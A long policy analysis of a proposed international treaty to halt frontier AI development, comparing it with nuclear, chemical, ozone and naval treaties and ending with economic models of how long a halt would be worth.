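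The draft could also use pay to redirect researchers. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. A similar fund could move AI researchers into medicine or materials science, which would probably benefit those fields. But it would also put the people most likely to discover a general method into laboratories where the treaty encourages them to experiment.

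Barnett notes that researchers could escape restrictions by moving to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research too. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret programme, but concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work undetected on an alternative to today's methods.

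### Discoveries in permitted work

Article VIII relies on officials being able to separate general methods from methods for a particular task, but some of the most important general methods began with particular tasks. In 2015, Microsoft researchers introduced residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, to improve image recognition. These connections make very deep networks much easier to train, and today's large language models depend on them. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs using human judgements about which behaviour was better. OpenAI later used the same approach to turn GPT-3 into a more helpful assistant. The draft would leave work such as image recognition and task-specific robotics unrestricted.

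For such cases, Article IX requires each state to set up secure channels for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries". Suppose a company's protein design team finds that a new training method halves its costs, and suspects it would do the same for a chatbot. The team would report the method, and officials would presumably classify it. The company might still be able to use the method in secret, but could not publish it and might struggle to explain its results to investors, journals or drug regulators.

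A team that never tests its method on language has nothing to report, so scientists would have good reason not to look too closely at whether their ideas were general. This could discourage the curiosity that makes basic research useful.

Keeping the method secret would be hard as well, because a residual connection fits in one line of code. Scher and colleagues follow American nuclear law, which treats some information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates free speech. The United States treated encryption as a weapon under its export rules until 1996, but Phil Zimmermann's program PGP had spread around the world years earlier.

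A leak alone would not ruin the treaty, because developers could use only listed methods in runs that need approval. A leaked technique would help small projects and cheats, but not large lawful developers. Drafters therefore have some reason to tolerate publication in permitted fields and focus on how people use the results in large runs. This approach would leave scientists much freer, but the hidden-chip problem would grow faster.

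### What earlier limits on research did

The economist Daniel Gross measured the effects of secrecy in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, most heavily in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

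Gross found that the affected firms moved their patenting away from the fields where the secrecy orders fell, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also held back commercial use and follow-up inventions, though it does seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. For general AI methods, treaty supporters would count slower follow-up work as a success. The length of the shift is worrying for everyone else, because it suggests that researchers might not return to a field soon after a treaty lifted its restrictions.

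A much milder rule also had a large effect. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still work on new lines with other money. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern used citations to early discoveries to track follow-up work, and estimated that American scientists produced 35–40% less of it than they would have without the policy.

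Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, so the limit discouraged a lot of lawful work at first. American research then recovered, mainly because scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners had the money and contacts to work around the limit. An AI treaty would ban some research outright, not just withdraw a subsidy, so its early effect could well be larger. If nearly every country joined, researchers would also have fewer potential partners outside the treaty.

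The most encouraging precedent is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where scientists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. The rules matched safety measures to the expected danger and, as Scher and colleagues note, ruled out a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the laboratories it funded, and it began relaxing them within a few years. Nobody has a comparable estimate of what the Asilomar rules cost.

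The guidelines still slowed some useful work. In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, a Harvard team had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England in 1978. Genentech and its partners built the gene from synthetic DNA, which the guidelines didn't cover, and succeeded first. American regulators approved the drug in 1982. The delay was small for a new field of medicine.

But Asilomar is a poor match for Article VIII. The biologists restricted certain dangerous experiments but could still improve the general technique, whereas the MIRI draft restricts the technique itself and allows particular uses. The biologists could also test whether their fears were justified, and they relaxed the rules when the danger looked smaller. AI researchers could not safely run the equivalent test for superintelligence if the draft's supporters are right about the danger.

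### AI systems that do AI research

Interviews and employment records can help governments track human researchers. They are much less useful if AI systems do the research, and by late 2026 these systems were doing a significant share of it.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

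*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The finding also concerns tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

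Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress is twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

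A separate experiment, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), tested whether models can choose good experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming each time, so that coding skill would not affect the result. The study recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computation than the experts to reach the same score, with a wide confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and did so at about a thirtieth of the cost.

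By this measure, the best models have doubled in efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. They now reach good results with far fewer experiments, but their final scores are still improving at roughly the old pace.

The size of the experiments matters even more for a treaty. Each attempt could use at most the equivalent of 40 hours on one H100, which sixteen H100s can provide in two and a half hours. Even at full speed, 40 H100-hours amount to only about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the level at which the MIRI draft requires a report. Useful AI research can therefore take place on hardware that the treaty would not monitor.

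However, one study suggests that people still supply many of the ideas in research, which would make limits on human researchers at least partly effective. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models only the literature up to 2025, asked them for more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. The test may understate what the models can do, because it penalises good ideas that no human had.

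### What this means for using existing models

Scher and colleagues would not let people freely run models that could substantially automate AI development, among others. In August 2025, no existing model seemed obviously able to do this. After the METR assessment, it is hard to argue that such models are still well in the future. In August 2026, Barnett still treated existing models as safe to run, but counted a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help build a dangerous one.

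Faster research would also shorten the times in the table. METR measured test scores, not the computation needed for a given ability, so its figure doesn't translate directly. But if threefold yearly progress became ninefold, the computation needed for an ability would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in about two years instead of four. After two years at that rate, the two-year run on 16 H100s would take nine days.

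A treaty might prevent much of this acceleration without restricting ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers can test a promising idea in a large training run because the company has many chips and skilled staff. The MIRI draft would make such runs illegal for everyone, so the same model would speed up research less. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, though it thought they might already have crossed their early warning threshold. Faster AI research at one company does not show that every customer's use of a model is dangerous.

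The mildest response would be to forbid restricted research whether people or AI systems carry it out, without restricting the models themselves. A government could probably enforce this against a company with hundreds of researchers, but it would have much more trouble enforcing it against one person who has a group of AI agents search for better training methods on 16 chips.

Governments could instead require companies to refuse such requests, but this would greatly hinder work that Article VIII encourages. A hospital training a model to read scans and a laboratory building a protein model ask for much the same help as someone improving a chatbot, such as faster training code, cleaner data, or a better way to choose settings. A filter strict enough to stop restricted research would often block the hospital and the laboratory too, while a looser one would let restricted research through.

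Downloadable models are even harder to restrict. Barnett notes that the parameters of the best open models fit on a cheap disk, at about a terabyte, and that a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train. Users can run these models themselves, without a company that could refuse their requests, and a state could not prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

Drafters could also allow unrestricted use only of models below a certain level of research ability, and keep stronger models on monitored services. Users would have lost little under that rule in 2025. By December 2026 it could cover the best models on sale, including ones companies use every day for ordinary programming.

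## What earlier treaties did to the industries they limited

Robinson and Üzümcü cite the control of nuclear weapons as a reason to think governments can manage AI, while Kratsios cites nuclear power as an industry that the world held back. Both views could be right, because a treaty can succeed in controlling a weapon and still hurt a related peaceful industry.

It is hard to tell how much a treaty hurt an industry. An industry that grew under a treaty might have grown faster without it, and one that shrank might have shrunk anyway. The best way to find out is to compare the industry with something similar that the treaty didn't affect, but that is difficult when nearly every country has joined. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, does have a good comparison. For nuclear power, nuclear explosions, the chemical industry and warships, the evidence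 is mostly dates, stated motives and rough contrasts between countries.

### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. Its other members may not make or acquire them and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members reaffirmed this right in 2000 and declared that the treaty "fosters the development of the peaceful uses of nuclear energy", as the Arms Control Association's *2000 NPT Review Conference Final Document* (2000) records.

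Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy but doesn't settle whether that right includes enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and weapons material, and a country that has enriched uranium to 4% has done about three-quarters of the work of getting it to 90%.

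Iran has long claimed that Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives it a right to enrich uranium, which the United States denies. A 2015 deal limited Iran to enriching to 3.67%, but the United States left the deal in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60%. The United Arab Emirates promised the United States in 2009 that it would not enrich at all. Its four reactors run on imported fuel and now supply about a quarter of its electricity.

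Civilian nuclear power expanded quickly in the treaty's first two decades, from about 80 reactors worldwide in 1970 to more than 400 by 1990, and then levelled off. It is hard to attribute either the growth or the levelling off to the treaty. American utilities largely stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s because of rising costs, slower growth in electricity demand and, after 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island. The United States is one of the five nuclear-weapon states, so the treaty doesn't require inspections there. Japan and South Korea accepted full inspections and kept building. France built more reactors for its size than any other country and didn't join until 1992, but as a nuclear-weapon state it would have been exempt from compulsory inspections anyway.

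Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* recounts that at a 1975 review conference, several members without nuclear weapons argued that inspections put them at a disadvantage. Countries outside the treaty could import nuclear equipment without opening all their peaceful work to the IAEA. That advantage later shrank. After India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974, many suppliers restricted nuclear trade with it until 2008. Nuclear power still provides only about 3% of India's electricity, partly because of those restrictions.

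Nuclear power's history suggests that a large AI industry could operate under inspection for decades. Enrichment is also a close match for AI training, because the lawful and forbidden products differ only in degree. But physicists can calculate how much uranium a bomb needs at a given level of enrichment, while Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. Drafters who copied Article IV into an AI treaty, with a right to "peaceful AI" and no mention of training, would invite the kind of argument diplomats have been having with Iran for more than twenty years.

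### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The NPT bars states without nuclear weapons from having any nuclear explosive, even one meant for digging a canal. To compensate, Article V promises them the benefits of peaceful explosions. The nuclear powers would supply the devices and charge as little as possible for them, with nothing added for research, according to the text in *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body.

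The United States set up Project Plowshare in 1957 to develop nuclear explosions for digging harbours and canals and increasing the output of gas wells. One plan would have used about 22 of them to cut a route through California's Bristol Mountains for a motorway and a railway. In 1962 the Sedan test in Nevada, about seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, moved more than 10 million tonnes of earth and left a crater 390 metres wide. In 1967 the Gasbuggy test in New Mexico raised gas production to six to eight times its previous rate, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*. But the gas from such tests contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and was too contaminated to sell.

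The Soviet programme was larger, with 124 explosions to the American 27. Soviet engineers used them to make a reservoir in Kazakhstan and underground storage for gas. They also set off five explosions to shut down runaway gas wells, and four of the five worked. At Urtabulak in Uzbekistan, a 30-kiloton device put out a fire that had burned for almost three years.

Treaties gradually restricted the peaceful use of nuclear explosions. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade any nuclear explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, so Plowshare's experiments risked breaching it, according to Physics Today. The treaty also banned nuclear explosions in space, which took away most of the momentum behind Project Orion, an American plan to propel spacecraft with small nuclear blasts. The project closed in 1965. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit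 each peaceful nuclear explosion to 150 kilotons.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went much further and banned "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), it still hasn't entered into force. Even so, no country has a programme of peaceful nuclear explosions.

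China held out longest for an exception to the test ban. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country "cannot abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology", according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). Iran proposed allowing individual explosions if four-fifths of the members agreed. Japan, Canada, Australia and Germany objected that any such exception would give the nuclear powers an excuse to keep their design teams and laboratories at work forever.

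The American delegation had a more basic objection. It did not foresee "any possibility of precluding military benefits" from a peaceful explosion, according to *Article VIII*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the treaty text. China settled for a clause that lets a future conference reconsider peaceful explosions, but members would have to reach consensus twice.

This is the clearest example of a lawful use that one treaty promised and a later one banned. The loss was probably small, though, and the test ban caused little of it. The United States had ended Plowshare in 1977, 19 years before the ban, because of environmental concerns and public opposition. Officials had approved no more crater tests after one in 1968 released radioactivity beyond the test site, according to *The Nuclear Testing Program*. The Soviet Union gave up its programme in the 1980s amid concerns about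 the environment and cost. No state without nuclear weapons ever asked for an explosion under Article V. Orion is a better example of a project lost to a treaty, but nobody knows whether it would have worked at full scale.

The diplomats' reasoning could easily apply to AI. A device for digging canals was also a bomb, and a very large general-purpose model trained to discover drugs might also be good at improving AI. If the technical body under the MIRI draft considered exempting a huge medical training run, it would have to ask whether the developer could avoid learning how to build more capable AI in general, a concern much like the American objection. It would also have to accept that the exemption would help a frontier training team maintain its skills, as Japan and Canada feared would happen with weapons designers. Governments that worried about superintelligence as much as they worried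 about nuclear testing might well refuse, even if the treaty had promised exemptions. The loss would be far more serious than it was with nuclear explosives, because people already pay for general-purpose models, while hardly anyone wanted canals dug with nuclear explosives.

### The chemical industry

The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has enforced since 1997, bans chemical weapons and defines them largely by purpose. Article II counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A water company may store tonnes of chlorine, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War, but an army that puts the same chlorine into shells breaks the treaty. The definition also covers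 poisons that nobody has invented yet, so a weapons chemist can't escape it by slightly altering a molecule.

Inspectors can't see a purpose, so the convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, with different rules for each.

| Schedule | Examples | Quantity rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, nitrogen mustard | A state may hold at most 1 tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
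| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Sites declare their activity above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once as a poison gas | Sites declare production above 30 tonnes, and inspections start above 200 tonnes |

The Chemical Weapons Convention caps a country's holdings only for Schedule 1 chemicals. A country must make most of these at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Other laboratories can make up to 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it, which matters because one type of nitrogen mustard is also a cancer drug. Production of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above set thresholds requires paperwork and inspections but isn't capped. A company can make a million tonnes of phosgene if it reports it and lets inspectors in.

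*Article XI Economic and Technological Development*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also requires members to apply the convention in a way that "avoids hampering the economic or technological development of States Parties". Members have the right to research, produce and trade chemicals for peaceful purposes, and must not keep restrictions among themselves that would impede these activities.

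Iran and some developing countries have long complained about the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly rich countries that coordinates export controls on chemicals. They see its controls as a breach of the promise in Article XI, while its members see them as part of their duty not to help anyone make chemical weapons. The OPCW calls upholding the ban while promoting trade "a very delicate balancing-act".

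The convention also accidentally hampered some harmless work. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is in Schedule 1, but laboratories need tiny amounts of it to test seafood. The original rules required 30 days' notice before any shipment to another country. In 1999 the members changed the rules so that shipments of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic use required notice only by the time of shipment. The change took about two and a half years, which was tolerable for a narrow problem with an obvious solution.

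Worldwide chemical sales are several times what they were in 1997, but much of the growth came from China's industrialisation, which would surely have happened without the convention. American chemical manufacturers' lobbying for the Senate to ratify the treaty is more telling, because it suggests that they expected the burden to be small. They also had reason to fear staying out, because members would stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members after three years.

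Banning chemicals by purpose makes sense because most of the danger comes from what people decide to do with them. Drafters could treat the misuse of AI the same way. If the treaty's supporters are right, this approach wouldn't work for superintelligence, which they expect to be dangerous whatever its developer intended. The MIRI draft therefore restricts training runs by size and presumes their purpose.

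The schedules are a more useful model, and the MIRI draft similarly divides training runs into three levels. But the chemical treaty puts its tightest limits on substances with very few peaceful uses, such as nerve agents, whereas the training runs that the MIRI draft bans would produce some of the industry's most valuable products. Article XI of the chemical treaty also protects research and the exchange of scientific information, while Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts both. Drafters who wanted a similar protection for AI would have to limit it to applications.

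### CFCs and their substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean microchips. In the 1970s, chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve CFC production and use by 1998. In 1990 and 1992, they strengthened this to a complete phase-out.

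The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time, and its members could agree to exempt essential uses, meaning uses that were necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no feasible alternative. In the best-known example, manufacturers kept using CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after the general phase-out, until they had inhalers with a different propellant. CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade of the signing, but the industries that had relied on CFCs, such as refrigeration, survived.

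Economists disagree about whether the Montreal Protocol caused companies to develop substitutes for CFCs or governments signed it because substitutes were already available. Dugoua set out to test this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023). She searched American patents and scientific journals for the names of 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

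For comparison, she used hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with the ozone layer. She chose the 28 pollutants whose counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. Her first estimate is a difference in differences:

effect ≈ (rise in yearly patents per substitute) − (rise in yearly patents per pollutant)

After adjustment for the documents' technical topics, each substitute had about 21 more patents a year from 1988 to 1992 than the earlier average of 5.4, an increase of almost 400%. Each also had nearly 13 more articles a year up to 1995 than the earlier average of 2.2, an increase of more than 500%.

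These figures count some inventions several times, because 40% of the patents mention more than one of the molecules. Dugoua's other method groups all 14 molecules together and compares them with a weighted mix of pollutants that had tracked them closely before the treaty. It gives 84 extra patents and 49 extra articles a year, increases of about 135% and 177%. The smaller estimates are safer, and even they mean work on substitutes more than doubled.

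Dialogue Earth argues instead that substitutes made it politically possible to regulate CFCs. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had identified HFC-134a as a replacement by 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Dugoua agrees that chemists had known about the molecules for decades, but they still had to test them for toxicity, learn to make them cheaply and redesign equipment. Manufacturers had abandoned this work around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation.

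Monthly patent counts rose gradually after the signing. If companies had secretly finished the work, they would have rushed to patent it in the first months. DuPont and its competitor Allied did apply for some influential patents within weeks, so they probably had a head start on a few technologies. Consumer pressure doesn't explain the increase very well either, since patents also rose sharply for almost all the substitutes that had only industrial uses.

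Dugoua's study is good evidence that a binding treaty can redirect research. It doesn't show that the protocol increased innovation overall, because the same engineers might otherwise have invented something else. *Estimating Technological Gains and Losses from Environmental Regulation* addresses this problem for the protocol's later Kigali Amendment, which restricts HFCs, a group of CFC substitutes that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The paper compares how often companies renew patents that the rules affect with how often they renew others.

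The protocol also opened the field to newcomers. Of the 566 firms that patented work on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had not done so before, and these newcomers accounted for 43% of the patents. Established producers had to replace their products too, whereas the MIRI draft would let established AI companies keep selling their existing ones.

A limit on AI training would also redirect research. Companies that couldn't build larger models would probably work harder on specialised tools and better uses for the models they had. They would also have a strong incentive to get more capability from each FLOP. Unlike better CFC substitutes, which made the Montreal Protocol easier to keep, better training methods make a compute threshold easier to get around. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research, which would suppress much of the inventiveness that a limit normally encourages.

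Dugoua thinks the protocol worked partly because it started modestly. Industry considered the first cuts feasible, meeting them lowered the expected cost of further cuts, and governments then agreed to a full phase-out. MIRI's gradual path to its agreement looks similar. But if early limits on AI mainly produced more efficient training methods, later limits would become harder to enforce, even if better specialised tools made them less burdensome.

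### Warships between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited quantity, much as a compute threshold does. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. New battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the five countries could not start building any for ten years.

The Washington Naval Treaty left merchant shipbuilding almost entirely free. Article XIV only stopped owners from preparing merchant ships in peacetime to carry guns larger than six inches. Article IX also protected some of the shipyards' work in progress by letting each navy convert two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. The United States completed the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* this way, and Japan the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Carriers had their own tonnage limit, but a navy could build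 as many cruisers as it liked, provided each was no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than eight inches.

Navies soon built dozens of cruisers at or near 10,000 tons, probably in large part because of the treaty. They had built armoured cruisers of that size before the First World War, but most of the cruisers they built during and just after the war were much smaller. The treaty's effect on carriers is less clear. Britain had completed a carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and the United States and Japan were already working on their first ones when they signed. Aircraft were improving quickly, so navies would have built large carriers eventually, but the treaty probably gave them some big hulls sooner.

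The firms that built battleships did worse. British makers of armour and heavy guns lost capacity that the navy needed when it rearmed in the late 1930s, although tight budgets and the Depression also contributed to the loss. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936, and the battleship race resumed.

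AI developers under a compute threshold would probably behave like the naval architects, training models right up to 10²⁴ FLOP and putting their remaining effort into whatever the treaty left open, such as better data or longer reasoning at run time. Much of this would be useful innovation, but some would weaken the limit, and governments would then want to extend the rules, as they did with cruisers. The MIRI draft includes separate limits on post-training, chips and research, which are meant to prevent such workarounds in advance. These limits make it harder to get around than the Washington treaty was, but they also leave developers fewer areas to move their work into.

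### How AI differs from the earlier industries

Most of these treaties relied on a physical difference between what they allowed and what they banned. An inspector can measure enrichment, identify a nerve agent or look up the size of a ship's guns. Peaceful nuclear explosions had no such difference from weapons tests, and negotiators gave up on protecting them. An inspector can also count the FLOP used to train a model, but a model trained with slightly less than 10²⁴ FLOP would be almost the same as one trained with slightly more. If safe and dangerous AI differ only in degree, and nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, any limit will forbid some harmless models or allow some dangerous ones.

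AI may also lack good substitutes. Engineers who wanted to replace CFCs knew roughly where to look, among similar molecules with fewer chlorine atoms. Aguirre's Tool AI is probably the best candidate to replace more capable general-purpose models. Specialised systems could do some of the work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. It's much less clear what would replace a better general-purpose model for someone whose job involves both law and software.

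The customers are different as well. Households didn't care which gas cooled their food, and buyers of nuclear electricity had no use for weapons-grade uranium. AI customers pay for general ability, which is also what worries the supporters of a treaty. In this respect, these customers resemble the navies, which wanted firepower and looked for other sources of it when a treaty limited one.

Past treaties may also make limits seem less costly to industry than they usually are. Dugoua discusses a well-known model by the economist Scott Barrett, in which many countries join an environmental agreement only when it costs them little. If arms control works in a similar way, governments mostly signed the treaties that didn't threaten an important industry and rejected the rest. The mild effects of the Chemical Weapons Convention would then be poor evidence about the effects of a treaty that stopped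 the AI industry's main work. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but argue that superintelligence is uniquely dangerous.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have much more at stake than DuPont did. In 1986 DuPont supplied about half of the American CFC market, but CFCs brought in only 2.2% of its revenue, according to figures Dugoua cites. It could have lost that entire business and remained a large chemical company. The two AI companies sell little except access to general-purpose models and products built on them, so under the MIRI draft they would have to find another way to grow.

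## How much progress a halt would give up

AI companies would lose revenue in a halt, and everyone else would lose the benefits of better models. In return, people would get time to make superintelligence safer. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out when that trade is worthwhile, and their answers range from launching superintelligence immediately to never launching it.

### The cost and benefit of one more year

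Suppose governments decide each year whether to allow superintelligence or wait another year. Waiting is worthwhile if:

fall in risk × value at stake > progress given up

The fall in risk is how much a year of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. The value at stake is all the future well-being a catastrophe would destroy, with later years discounted at a yearly rate. The progress given up is the extra well-being people could expect from superintelligence during the year of research.

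For example, suppose one year of the world's present well-being counts as 1, and a successful superintelligence would permanently double it to 2. At a discount rate of 2%, getting 2 a year forever is worth 2 ÷ 0.02, or 100. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe starts at 10% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

In the first year, the risk falls from 10% to 9%, so waiting gains 0.01 × 100, or 1. An immediate launch gives a 90% chance of 2, which averages 1.8, while waiting gives a certain 1. Waiting therefore gives up 0.8, which is less than it gains, so it is worthwhile. In the second year, waiting gains 0.9 and gives up 0.82. In the third, it would gain 0.81 and give up 0.84, so the best halt lasts two years.

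The best length changes a lot with the starting risk and the discount rate:

| Starting risk | 1% discount rate | 2% discount rate | 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 year | No halt | No halt |
| 10% | 8 years | 2 years | No halt |
| 20% | 15 years | 9 years | 2 years |
| 40% | 21 years | 15 years | 9 years |

Two people who agree on every other assumption could still disagree about whether to halt at all. The speed of safety research matters just as much. If research removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting in the 10% example would gain 0.1 and give up 0.8. If research achieved nothing, governments would have to choose between launching now and never launching, and in this example they should never launch if the risk is above 50%.

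The example overstates the progress a halt would give up in one respect, because it holds well-being at 1 until the launch. Under the MIRI draft, people would keep using existing models and finding new uses for them, so life could improve during the halt.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for becoming richer. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a fixed chance of killing everyone each year it runs, and that society chooses how long to run it.

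How long people should keep running AI depends on how much they value a year of life compared with a year's consumption. For the United States, Jones uses $250,000 for a year of life and about $40,000 for a year's consumption, a ratio of about 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them. They should keep running AI until the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 if growth is 10% and the risk is 1%.

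How soon the ratio reaches 10 depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then run AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. With a yearly risk of 2%, society should stop immediately in both cases, because the stopping point falls to 5 (10 ÷ 2) and the ratio is already 6.

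Jones admits that the 1% and 2% figures are "completely made up". The choice switches from running AI to stopping at once when the risk of extinction reaches about 1.7% a year, and nobody can estimate that risk so precisely.

In a second model, society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| What AI provides | Gamma just above 1 | Gamma of 2 | Gamma of 3 |
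|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

On Jones's figures with gamma at 2, even infinite wealth would make life only about a sixth better than it is in America today. If superintelligence improved well-being by only a sixth in the worked example, the best halt would be 14 years instead of two, given a 10% risk and a 2% discount rate.

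Longer lives matter much more than extra wealth. Extra money matters less as people get richer, but Jones points out that lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. The case against a long halt is therefore much stronger if superintelligence would cure diseases and slow ageing than if it would mainly make people richer.

The models leave out waiting for AI to become safer, though Jones notes that waiting may be best. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, added pauses to the analysis. Some of the original results were wrong because of a coding error. In the corrected results, released with new code in August 2025, a pause was best in some of the cases.

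### Bostrom on the people who would die waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, for whom refusing the operation is also risky.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone had a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying each year, about 0.07%, they could expect roughly 1,400. A launch with probability x of killing everyone therefore lengthens the average life if:

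(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for delay. Safety research lowers the risk while people wait, but some of them die first. These are his best waiting times for a few cases:

| Starting risk | Share of remaining risk removed each year | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
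|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | Launch now | 29 years |
| 50% | None | Launch now | Never |

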